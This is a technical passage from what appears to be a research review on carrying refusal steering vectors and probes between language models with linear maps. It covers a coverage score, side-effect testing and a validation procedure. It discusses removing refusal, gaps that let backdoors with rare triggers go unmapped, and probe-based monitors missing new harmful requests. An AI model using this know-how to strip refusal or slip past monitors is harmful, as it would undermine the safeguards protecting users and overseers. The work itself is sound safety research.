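"A few" means 16 prompts of each kind for refusal, 10 questions per dataset for correctness and 10 reviews for sentiment. "Many" means 256 of each kind, 200 questions and 256 reviews. The intervals come from resampling models rather than pairs, because pairs that share a model aren't independent. This makes them two to three times as wide.

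The ARC intervals are so wide that, through the general map, the carried direction might on average be somewhat harmful or recover nearly half of the gain. The refusal result is much firmer. Of the 500 runs with the 32 added prompts, 97% recovered at least 80% of the native effect. The weakest run recovered 44%. Most of the weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the receiving model, where the native effect is small and the ratio is therefore less stable.

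When the fit included harmful prompts, model size and family hardly affected refusal. A vector from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B. Without those prompts, average recovery depended heavily on the receiving model, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

The 54% recovery may understate how accurate the carried direction was, because refusal rises steeply with steering strength. In one seed, native vectors produced 27% refusals at a strength of 0.2 and 66% at 0.4. A slightly misdirected vector acts like a native vector at lower strength, so it can lose much of its effect. Over the whole range of strengths, the general map recovered 67% and the map with many task prompts recovered 95%.

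The ARC result shows that matching the topic is not enough. The general set contained 600 ARC questions, yet recovery was only 16%. The correctness direction is used on activations for a question followed by a possible answer, but the general set contained only questions. The added prompts paired questions with possible answers without revealing which answers were correct.

Maps fitted on suitable prompts also carried over the removal of refusal, most reliably with a separate direction for each layer.

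### What the 102% shows

The refusal test counted refusals of harmless prompts. With a vector that the map had transferred well, Llama-3.1-70B refused to name three jobs in computer programming. Such refusals are good evidence that the vector causes refusal, but they don't show that the model would refuse the right requests.

Random source directions carried through the general map recovered 0% of the refusal effect, so that map didn't turn arbitrary inputs into refusal vectors. But the controls didn't include sending random source directions through the maps fitted on harmful prompts, and those are the maps that could produce the receiving model's own refusal direction from many different inputs. The 54% is therefore better evidence that the models share something about refusal, while the 102% shows mainly that a linear map can match up the harmful and harmless groups once it has been fitted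 on examples of both.

A native vector built from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so carrying the refusal vector over helped little in practice. Carrying over the other tools helped more. On ARC, the carried direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions in the receiving model. A sentiment probe carried over using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

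If a team can't obtain suitable prompts, it can still choose the source model carefully. For each receiving model, Armstrong's group picked the source whose mapped activations disturbed ordinary next-token predictions least. This raised refusal recovery through the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

The same dependence on data had already appeared within a single model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two sparse autoencoders for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, one trained on web text and one on chat conversations. They explained similar shares of the variance on chat data (75% and 81%, respectively), but the web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than the chat autoencoder did with one. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the autoencoder to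 learn a dedicated feature for them.

### The coverage score

Armstrong's group turned this idea into a score that a team can compute before trying the edit. Put the centred source activations in a matrix X, one fitting prompt per row, and the receiving model's in Y. The ridge map is then

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Suppose the two models really are linearly related, so that each receiving activation is h' = hA + b + ε. Here A is the true relation and ε is noise unrelated to the source activation. Substituting this into the ridge solution and averaging over the noise gives the carried version of a steering vector v:

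vP = vSA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

The native vector is vA on average, so the two differ only because ridge regression first replaces v with vS. Coverage is the share of v's length that survives this step:

c = ‖vS‖ / ‖v‖

The score lies between 0 and 1. S is the ridge shrinkage described earlier, which multiplies v's component along each principal direction of the fitting data by s/(s + λ). Here s is the sum of the prompts' squared deviations along that direction, which is an eigenvalue of XᵀX.

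Take two principal directions with eigenvalues 990 and 10, a penalty of 10, and the edit v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The map keeps 990/1,000 of the first component and 10/20 of the second:

vS = (0.99 × 0.6, 0.5 × 0.8) = (0.594, 0.4)

c = √(0.594² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72

Suppose the team adds prompts that vary along the second direction and raise its eigenvalue to 990. The refitted map keeps 99% of both components, so vS = (0.594, 0.792) and c = 0.99. If A is the identity, the vector carried before the prompts were added points 19 degrees away from the native one, while the vector carried afterward points in the same direction as the native one and is 1% shorter.

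The paper's proposition makes this general. Its assumption is that the linear relation holds, with noise that averages zero and is independent of the source activations, on both the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the edit. The difference between the average carried and native vectors is then

vP − vA = −λv(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹A

and the angle θ between them satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖v‖ / ‖vA‖

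The norm ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any unit vector, so the factor κ is at least 1. It is large when A shrinks the edit much more than it shrinks other directions.

The bound can be loose. In the example with κ = 1, a score of 0.72 guarantees only that the angle is below about 44 degrees, although the real angle is 19. With κ = 8, even a score of 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side exceeds 1. The proposition also describes averages over the noise, before the carried vector is rescaled. A particular vector with low coverage may be mostly noise.

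The linearity assumption has some support. Armstrong's group fitted separate linear maps to each prompt's nearest neighbours and compared them with a single map for all prompts. Maps fitted on 25 to 400 neighbours were less accurate than the single map, and those fitted on 800 to 1,600 were at best slightly more accurate. However, this test used ordinary questions, so it doesn't show that the relation is equally linear for harmful requests.

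### How well the score predicts recovery

Armstrong's group compared coverage with recovery in more than 16,000 runs. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Average recovery was 99% for refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% for those with coverage below 0.8.

These correlations are weaker evidence about individual pairs than the number of runs suggests. The 3,500 refusal runs come from seven fitting sets, each used with 100 pairs and five seeds. Five of the seven sets include harmful requests, so much of the correlation reflects differences among maps fitted on such requests, on ordinary questions alone and on arithmetic alone. Among maps fitted on ordinary questions, coverage didn't predict which pairs would do well (rank correlation −0.05).

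The same score also means different things for different tools, as these averages show.

| Fitting prompts | Refusal: score, recovery | ARC: score, recovery | TruthfulQA: score, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.46, 2% | 0.31, −65% | 0.32, 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88, 54% | 0.58, 16% | 0.64, 77% |
| With many task prompts | 0.995, 102% | 0.83, 88% | 0.93, 98% |

A score of 0.64 corresponded to 77% recovery on TruthfulQA, while a score of 0.88 corresponded to only 54% recovery for refusal. A cutoff of 0.95 is therefore reasonable for a refusal vector added this way, but it may not suit other edits.

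*PRISM* is a counterexample. It fitted its maps only on harmless tool-use prompts, then used them to carry over directions associated with unsafe tool calls and subtracted those directions. The fitted part of the source space held 59% of the direction's squared length for one Ministral pair and 42% for one Llama pair. Coverage can be at most the square roots of these shares, 0.77 and 0.65. Both edits should have failed by the standard of the refusal experiments.

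Instead, unsafe calls fell by about 8 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B, from a baseline of 19%, and by 35 points in Llama-3.1-70B, from 48%. Random directions changed the rates by less than 2 points. Some of the Llama effect may not be specific, since a direction built from shuffled labels produced half the reduction. The Llama estimate also ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI model judged the calls. Even so, low coverage doesn't mean that an edit will fail. The harmless prompts had the same tool-use format as the unsafe ones, which may have helped the maps preserve the part of the direction that mattered.

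Sadeghi and Becker independently found results consistent with the one for ordinary questions. Their maps, fitted on encyclopedia sentences, explained 48–70% of the variance in new neutral text but much less in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sentiment vectors carried across by the maps had 65–93% of the native effect, and truthfulness vectors generally had less. Sadeghi and Becker didn't refit the maps with texts about these concepts, so their results confirm the partial loss but don't show whether refitting remedies it.

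They also found that a carried vector can work without resembling the native one. Two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma were roughly perpendicular to Gemma's own vector, yet had 70% and 72% of its effect. Most of the native vector's length probably lay in directions unrelated to sentiment. The proposition bounds the angle to the native vector, so by that measure these useful vectors would be failures.

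### A high score without a matching direction

Coverage can also be high for an edit that can't work, which is the more dangerous error. Coverage depends on the edit, the source model's activations and λ. The receiving model affects it only through λ, which Armstrong's group chose by how well each map predicted held-out activations. That measure averages over every direction, so if the receiving model lacked one direction, λ and therefore coverage would hardly change.

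In the earlier example of two models with three axes, the receiving model lacked the harmfulness axis that the edit used. Suppose the fitting prompts vary so much in harmfulness that this axis has an eigenvalue of 990, and the penalty is 10. Coverage is then 0.99, but A sends the axis to zero, so the average carried vector is also zero. The proposition still holds because the native difference of means is zero too, but it provides no reassurance because κ is infinite. In practice, the rescaled vector would be noise.

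The linear assumption can also fail when the receiving model does represent harmfulness. For example, its activations may encode dangerous intent that the source model's activations don't yet encode at the chosen layer. The map's noise term would then differ between harmful and harmless requests, and the native vector would contain a part that no map from that source layer could supply. Fitting the map on more prompts would raise coverage without restoring that part.

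A team can catch some of these cases by running the edit's defining prompts through the receiving model and measuring how well the map predicts that model's activations. This measure needs no labels, and for refusal it correlated with recovery slightly better than coverage did (0.74 compared with 0.67), but it still averages over directions. Because the refusal prompts are already sorted into harmful and harmless, the team can also check whether the carried direction separates the two groups in the receiving model, and a high coverage score is irrelevant if it doesn't.

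A direction that passes this check may still have little effect. Usama and Chang could read correctness information across models, but it hardly influenced the answers. No fitting set can make a receiving model use information that doesn't normally affect its output.

### Why maps failed across domains

Three of the coverage study's researchers had earlier interpreted a similar failure differently. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On new questions from the same set, the maps had an average R² of 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K. R² fell to −3.83 when the researchers applied the TruthfulQA maps to GSM8K, and to −1.73 when they applied the GSM8K maps to TruthfulQA. It fell in both directions for all 20 pairs, and the researchers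 concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of activation space.

A negative R² means that the map predicts worse than always guessing the new domain's average activation. A map can get a negative R² by misplacing the whole domain. For example, if arithmetic activations have a total variance of 1 and the map misplaces their average by a distance of 2, the average squared error is at least 4, so R² is at most −3. But an error that is the same for every prompt cancels in a steering vector, as the map's offset does, so the negative R² alone doesn't show that the map would lose a steering vector. The 2% refusal recovery through arithmetic-only maps is more direct evidence.

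The later study repeated the comparison with nine domains and 110 pairs. Maps fitted on one domain averaged an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47. Armstrong and colleagues now conclude that the earlier maps failed because they had to extrapolate beyond their fitting data, and that the failure disappears once the data include the new domain.

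This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't rule out separate subspaces. If activations for arithmetic and factual questions vary along perpendicular directions, a map fitted on one domain contains no information about the other, while a single linear map fitted on both can handle each correctly. The new result refutes the idea that each domain needs its own map, but it is consistent with the earlier paper's advice to fit the map on data that represent the domain where the edit will act.

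Even maps fitted on eight domains predicted the ninth poorly, with an average R² of −0.62. The number of prompts from each domain also matters. A map fitted on all nine domains reached an R² of 0.27 with 600 prompts in total and 0.47 with 5,400.

### Inputs that nobody planned for

Users will send requests unlike any in the fitting set, and the later layers may respond differently to the same steering vector on those requests.

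A probe carried with a ridge map from the receiving model back to the source has a different weakness. It gives no weight to directions in which the receiving model's activations never varied in the data used to fit the map. A new kind of harmful request might show up mainly in such a direction, and the monitor would miss it. The native probe might miss it too, if its training data lacked similar requests.

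A perfect map wouldn't remove this problem, since a tool can fail on new inputs even in its original model. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested whether neurons that predict false statements in one domain also do so in others, such as law, science and computer code. In each of five models, the average AUC was at least 0.16 lower in the new domains. Some predictors did worse than chance, so activity that indicated an error in one domain indicated a correct answer in another. A team should test the original tool on varied inputs before attributing failures to the map.

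### Behaviours spread over several directions

The coverage score applies to one vector at a time, but some behaviours involve several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found directions for 11 kinds of refusal, which typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Fitting the map on prompts about weapons could cover the direction for refusing dangerous requests but leave the direction for another kind of refusal almost uncovered.

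*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but even five directions don't reliably capture refusal in general. The strong results for a single carried vector may therefore hold for standard harmful requests but not for every case where a model should decline.

For an edit with several directions, a team can compute coverage for each one and pay most attention to the lowest score. An average would hide a poorly covered direction, since four directions at 0.99 and one at 0.2 average 0.83. Combinations of directions also need checking, because two similar directions can both have high coverage while the small difference between them has almost none. The map would then merge two edits that were distinct in the source model.

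### Rare triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary fitting prompts almost never contain the trigger, so they provide little information about the direction that an edit against the backdoor would use.

Suppose the trigger moves the source model's activation by a distance of 1 along a direction in which no other prompt varies. With k triggered prompts among many thousands, the eigenvalue for that direction is about k. If λ is 10, the map keeps k/(k + 10) of the direction, which is 0% with no triggered prompts, 9% with one, 62% with 16 and 91% with 100. A few accidental examples in a large dataset would not be enough to keep most of the direction.

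Coverage is useful here if the team knows the trigger phrase. The team can build the source vector from prompts with and without the phrase, see that the coverage score is low, and add more examples to the data used to fit the map. An earlier study did transfer backdoor-removal vectors between small models, but, as Armstrong and colleagues note, it trained its maps on data from the task itself.

If nobody knows the trigger, there is no vector to score. The map can have high coverage for every known edit and still have no information about the backdoor, and R² on ordinary prompts won't reveal the gap.

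A backdoor can also come from a few examples in one model's training data, so two models may not share it. If only the receiving model has it, the source model may process the trigger like any other odd phrase. Adding triggered prompts to the fit wouldn't help then, because there is no edit against that backdoor to transfer from the source model. The team would have to find and test an edit in the receiving model.

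## Side effects of a carried edit

A carried refusal vector can cause as many refusals as the native one and still be worse to use. Recovery measures only the intended behaviour, so it does not capture the side effects that native vectors already have or any that the map adds.

### How mapping error adds to the cost

If the toy model from the first section had a third number unrelated to refusal, its native refusal vector would be (3, 4, 0). A map might instead produce (2.4, 3.2, 3). This carried vector has the same length as the native one, 5, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. It pushes the model towards refusal four fifths as hard as the native vector does, and it also shifts the unrelated number by 3.

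A team that wants the full native effect will raise the strength. Multiplying the carried vector by 1.25 gives (3, 4, 3.75), which is the whole native vector plus an unwanted part three quarters as long. In general, if the angle between the carried and native vectors is θ, scaling up to the full native effect makes the unwanted part tan θ times as long as the native vector. That ratio is 1 at 45 degrees and 1.7 at 60 degrees.

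As an edit gets stronger, the general disturbance also grows faster than the intended effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measures this disturbance on neutral prompts with KL divergence, which shows how far an edit moves the model's next-token probabilities. For small edits, the intended effect grows in proportion to the strength, but KL divergence grows with its square, so raising the strength by 25% raises the effect by 25% and KL divergence by about 56%.

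### What to measure

The team runs each test on the receiving model without an edit, with the native edit and with the carried edit.

| Side effect | Test prompts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | Ordinary instructions, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | Share refused |
| Loss of general ability | Knowledge, reasoning and maths questions | Accuracy, and how many answers changed each way |
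| Broken text | Open-ended requests with a generous length limit | Share of replies that loop, stop after a word or two, or never end |
| Changes in other safety behaviour | Tests of bias, invented facts, flattery and resistance to misuse | Change on each test separately |
| Decline over a conversation | A fixed series of follow-up requests | All of the above at each turn, plus repetition between turns |

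The studies that measured these effects in detail all used native edits. For a refusal vector, the first row of the table matters most. Siu and colleagues left out vectors that add refusal partly because such vectors tend to make a model refuse everything. Armstrong and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts as successes, so their recovery figures can't show whether a carried vector has this effect.

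*SteerCheck* shows why a test needs prompts where the user is right as well as prompts where the user is wrong. Its vectors were meant to stop models from agreeing with users who were wrong. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the models did better with the vectors when the user was wrong. In three of the four, they also did worse when the user was right, so the vectors may simply have made them disagree more.

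Accuracy can stay the same even when an edit changes many answers, for example by correcting 20 and spoiling 20 others. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) therefore count gains and losses separately in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, where they steer models to acknowledge hints in their reasoning. In some cases, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Accuracy on the underlying questions fell by at most 7 percentage points, and broken reasoning became 2 to 3 points more common on average.

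The test should also include tasks the model already does well. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took vectors built from a model's reasoning errors and applied them to problems the model already got right at least 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.4%, as one would expect if the vectors mainly pushed the model towards a particular answer label.

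For other safety behaviours, Siu and colleagues combine the changes across tests into one number:

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is 0, but this measure gives 10. The individual scores still matter because the same kind of edit can have opposite side effects in different models. Steering to reduce invented facts moved political views by as much as 25 points to the right in one model and 28 points to the left in another.

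Side effects can also grow on unfamiliar prompts while the intended effect stays the same. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built vectors from English text and tested them in four other languages. With difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-2-2B, the intended effect was 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. But relevance to the request fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the others.

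They also compared steering with a written prompt asking for the same behaviour. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without causing more side effects overall. They mostly targeted topics and styles rather than refusal, but a system prompt is easy to add as another baseline.

### Long conversations

An edit that looks fine in a single reply can still fail later in the conversation, because steered replies stay in the model's context and small faults can accumulate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns. With ordinary difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetition loops. With a system prompt, the share fell only from 91% to 71%.

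The intended effect can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained steering method over ten turns, and the method's overall score averaged 0.65 lower on turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone. By turn 10 the score was 0.75, whereas a version trained on longer conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measure repetition by counting sentences that closely match one from an earlier turn and by computing the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared. Both measures rise as a conversation grows, even without steering, so an unsteered conversation is needed for comparison. Adding a fixed vector at every token caused heavy repetition, while methods that changed only tokens below a threshold caused much less.

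### Whether an ability budget holds

Teams often choose the strongest setting that keeps the loss of ability within a limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether such settings stay within the limit on new questions. He built native vectors for seven behaviours in four models and steered each behaviour up and down, which gave 56 cases. For each case, he chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, then chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then froze the settings and tested them on held-out questions.

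With the 1-point budget, only 24 cases had a usable setting other than no steering. Of these, 9 (38%) kept their effect and stayed within budget on the held-out tests, compared with 40 of 55 (73%) with the 3-point budget and 43 of 56 (77%) with the 5-point budget. The average intended effect barely changed, from 0.125 on the selection data to 0.124 on the held-out data, so most failures under the 1-point budget came from the ability tests.

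Some of those failures may be statistical. An edit passed only if the lower end of its 95% interval stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. Suppose an edit changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half for better and half for worse, so it causes no real loss. The interval still extends about 1 point below the measured change, so the edit would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on one benchmark alone. Raj gives a similar warning. Choosing among several edit strengths also favours those whose measured loss happened to be low, so the chosen strength needs a fresh test whatever the budget.

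A budget protects only the abilities it covers. The 3-point budget didn't include arithmetic word problems, and at the settings chosen with it, accuracy on them fell by 10 points on average. This test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

Other problems appeared in free-form writing. Replies steered towards refusal had an average refusal score of 2.51 out of 4, slightly below the 2.62 for unsteered replies, although Raj had chosen the settings because they worked on two-option questions. In 12 of 288 sets of matched replies, at least one reply was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and all 12 sets came from Llama 3.1.

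Comparing vectors geometrically cannot replace these tests. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed another and compared the size of the change with how closely the two vectors aligned. The rank correlation was 0.04, or 0.29 with signs included, so the angle between the vectors weakly predicted the direction of a side effect but barely predicted its size.

### Reducing the safety cost

Steering that looks harmless can weaken a model's other safeguards. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that they could undo most of this damage by changing the steering vector v after building it. They learn a unit vector r and remove its direction from v, just as other edits remove a direction from an activation.

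Training optimizes r so that the model is at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. The new vector must also have nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour as the old one, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. Each of these two constraints has a weight that rises when the current r violates it and falls when r satisfies it.

The table shows the average share of harmful test requests that drew an unsafe answer, across three steered behaviours and seven test conditions.

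| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors produced between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered rate. The constraints were necessary to keep these false refusals near that rate. In one test on Llama, dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 percentage points.

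Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because subtracting a learned direction can also add an effect that the vector did not have. For example, suppose the steering vector v is (1, 0), where the second number represents a push towards refusal. Subtracting the part of v along the learned direction r = (0.5, −0.87) leaves about (0.75, 0.43), which pushes towards refusal although v did not. This may be why both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering.

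The method should also work on a carried vector, but Li and Kasneci tested it only on native ones. A team would need to apply it in the receiving model, because the map can add new unwanted parts to a vector that was corrected in the source model.

### Separating the map's cost from the edit's own

Most of the evidence on side effects of carried edits concerns whether the text is coherent. Armstrong and colleagues found that at most 0.4% of outputs were broken on average, though their steered replies were only 48 tokens long. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, 77–100% of replies passed a coherence check with carried directions, compared with 93–100% with native ones. Nobody appears to have compared carried and native edits at equal effect across false refusals, general ability and long conversations.

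The side effects of the carried and native edits have to be compared at equal effect, because a weak edit usually has few side effects. Sudakov and colleagues come close to this by testing carried vectors at their original strength and at a strength retuned in the receiving model, but neither guarantees the same effect as the native edit. A team can instead try several strengths on separate prompts and choose the one at which the carried vector causes as many correct refusals as the native vector.

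The team can then split the carried vector c into a part along the native vector n and a remainder:

part along n = (c · n / n · n) n

remainder = c − part along n

The table applies this to the toy vectors, with invented results.

| Vector added | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3% | 80% |
| Native, (3, 4, 0) | 90% | 8% | 78% |
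| Carried, original strength, (2.4, 3.2, 3) | 84% | 11% | 76% |
| Carried, equal effect, (3, 4, 3.75) | 90% | 15% | 74% |
| Remainder alone, (0, 0, 3.75) | 60% | 9% | 76% |
| Random direction of length 3.75 | 60% | 4% | 79% |

The native edit raises false refusals by 5 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points. At equal effect, the map raises false refusals by another 7 points and lowers accuracy by another 4. If the vectors had been compared at the original strength, the map's share would have appeared to be only 3 and 2 points.

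The remainder alone accounts for 6 of the 7 extra points of false refusals and all 4 points of lost accuracy. The seventh point appears only when the two parts act together. A random vector of the same length does much less harm, so the remainder's direction matters as well as its length. Here the part along n is exactly the native vector. In a real model it may be longer or shorter, because the remainder can help or hinder refusal, so the part along n needs a separate run.

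A small test can easily miss these gaps. With 250 harmless prompts per condition, a difference between 8% and 15% is about 2.5 standard errors. With 500 questions, the difference between 78% and 74% accuracy is only about 1.5.

The remainder can contribute to the intended effect, so it isn't necessarily an error. Luo and colleagues tested 960 directions in Qwen3-14B, all adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the native one had 73% of its effect on average, and nearly perpendicular ones had 29%. The study covered only one behaviour at one layer. Some of the remainder may also be sampling noise, because the native vector is an estimate. To measure how large a remainder this noise alone would produce, researchers can build the native vector twice from separate prompts, then split one version into a part along the other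 and a remainder.

If the remainder only does harm, removing it leaves a vector that points along the native one, which the team already has. The team could then use the native edit, or refit the map and repeat the comparison.

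## A step-by-step validation procedure

There is no established standard for validating a map between two language models, and general guidance on evaluation is also new. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, excludes refusal testing from its best-practice document. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that causal inference has a theory of when an effect found in one setting holds in another, but interpretability researchers have largely not adopted it.

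The closest thing to a protocol is a checklist in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, which covers steering vectors but not activation maps. The procedure below combines evidence from many separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Carry the edit or rebuild it

A team that has the prompts behind a source vector can usually run them through the receiving model and build the edit there. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough. The vector transferred from the source model is still useful for checking the native one, as it was for the suspect native French vector in the Gemma language experiments.

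The labelled examples that defined a source probe can usually define a native one too, because a positive film review is positive whichever model processes it. Native labels are missing in two situations. One is that the source team shared only the vector, perhaps because its prompts are confidential or dangerous. The other is that the label describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether it answered correctly, so someone has to collect it again for each model.

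Even without labels, a team should first try the direction along which the receiving model's activations vary most. Armstrong and colleagues found that this direction recovered 92% of the refusal effect with 32 prompts, using the prompt categories only to decide which way it pointed. It failed for other tools, doing worse than no direction at all on the ARC science questions and proving 22 points less accurate than the native probe for sentiment. Carrying a tool over from another model makes most sense where this simpler method fails.

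A detector transferred from another model can also help when labels are scarce. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a harm detector transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than one trained on the same few labels, with both set to a 5% false-alarm rate. But the same study found that steering towards refusal whenever a detector flagged a prompt worked no better than returning a fixed refusal, so a team with a good detector may not need a steering vector.

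### The steps in order

The early steps need only recorded activations, while the later ones require generating and judging text.

| Step | What failure means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the criteria in advance | No result would count as a failure | Don't start |
| 2. Split the data | The test prompts influenced the edit or its settings | Split again and rerun everything affected |
| 3. Screen layers | The models look no more alike than with shuffled prompts, or the native edit has no effect at any layer | Try another source model or fix the native edit; otherwise stop |
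| 4. Check held-out fit along the edit's direction | The map loses or shrinks what the edit uses | Refit with more relevant prompts or another layer; stop if that fails too |
| 5. Check coverage | The fitting prompts hardly vary along the edit | Add prompts that do, and refit |
| 6. Check that mapped activations look normal | The receiving model gets inputs outside its usual range | Refit by direct matching; stop if the problem remains |
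| 7. Test against native and control edits | A weak effect suggests a poor map or strength; equally strong controls mean the effect isn't specific | Refit if weak; stop if not specific |
| 8. Test side effects | The edit does more damage than the team can accept | Refit once or use the native edit; stop if neither passes |
| 9. Retest after any model update | The old results no longer apply | Switch the edit off and return to step 3 |

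### Criteria and data

The criteria should include the smallest acceptable recovery, the largest acceptable effect of any control, a limit on each side effect and the number of refits allowed. Syed allows a control to have up to half of the real direction's effect, but a safety edit should have a stricter limit, such as a fifth.

A small pilot reduces the chance that the criteria will need to change later. Cárdenas Piepereit found in a pilot that his model wrote repeated symbols with or without an injected activation, and he fixed this before the main run. If a criterion still has to change, the team can report the results under both the old and new versions. Armstrong and colleagues did this after finding that removing Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction made all its replies repetitive.

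The team needs separate prompts for defining the edit, fitting the map, choosing layers and strengths, and running the final test. Public collections of harmful prompts overlap, so the team should remove duplicates before splitting them and keep paraphrases of a request in the same split. It should also shuffle the prompts. In Armstrong and colleagues' first run, the smallest sets of reviews added to the map were the first ones on the list, which all happened to be positive.

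### Layers, fit and coverage

Passing the similarity screen is weak evidence that a map will work for safety edits. The chat models that Armstrong's group compared had an average CKA of 0.84 at middle depth, against 0.01 for shuffled prompts, but maps fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 54% of the refusal effect.

If a native edit exists, the team should also try it at several depths. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal vector could make it refuse every harmless test prompt when added a quarter or half of the way through the model, but at most 6% when added three quarters of the way through. Qwen2.5-72B's vector worked only at three quarters. Matching the two models' layers by relative depth would therefore have put the edit in the wrong place in at least one of them.

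For step 4, let u be the native vector scaled to length 1, or the carried vector if no native one exists. On held-out prompts that are half harmful and half harmless, compute

R²ᵤ = 1 − Σ((y − ŷ) · u)² / Σ((y − ȳ) · u)²

This is the usual R² restricted to one direction. The team should also compare the gap between the two groups' averages along u in the mapped and real activations. An error that is the same for every prompt lowers R²ᵤ but doesn't change this gap, so it doesn't affect a steering vector either. If u is the carried vector, the gap must also be clear in the real activations, because a map can accurately predict activations along a direction that has nothing to do with refusal.

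For refusal, the team can aim for the coverage score of 0.95 suggested earlier. If the score is low, the team adds prompts and refits instead of stopping. It then runs the normality check before adding any edit.

### Auditing the alignment itself

A bug in the code that fits or applies the map can invalidate every later result. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) show how to look for one. They trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and used Procrustes rotations to move each network's final classification layer into the others' coordinates.

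The first check was to transform a classifier and its own network's activations in the same way, then confirm that the outputs exactly matched the originals. This catches errors such as a missing offset or a transposed matrix. It doesn't show that two networks match, and outputs across networks were still off by about 13%.

Truong and Phan also checked the part of the rotation that the data didn't determine. Activations had 512 entries, but in the three networks they examined, the images varied along only 45 to 50 dimensions. Any rotation of the remaining dimensions fits equally well. They replaced that part with random alternatives and found that the outputs didn't change. Their first version of this test also had a bug, which a numerical check revealed. A team using Procrustes can run the same test on a carried vector. If the vector changes when the undetermined part does, the fitting data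 didn't fully determine how to map it.

Refitting the rotations on ten fresh samples of images changed the errors by only about 0.1%. The last problem was a data leak. To identify which network a moved classifier came from, the researchers subtracted a baseline that they had computed partly from the test data. They had to fix this and rerun the analysis to learn that the leak was harmless. All 20 identifications were still correct, and the narrowest margin fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

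The identification task was easy because each comparison used the same moved classifier on two different sets of images. Truong and Phan also stress that detecting a network's signature doesn't show that the signature would influence another network after a transplant. Their audit is a good example to follow for steps 2 to 5 but can't replace step 7.

### Testing the edit

The team freezes the layer and strength before the final test. Raj ran his controls only at frozen settings, with 20 random directions and 20 directions built from shuffled labels for each setting. In a stricter comparison, he adjusted the random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, which is a fairer match than giving them the same length as the real vector.

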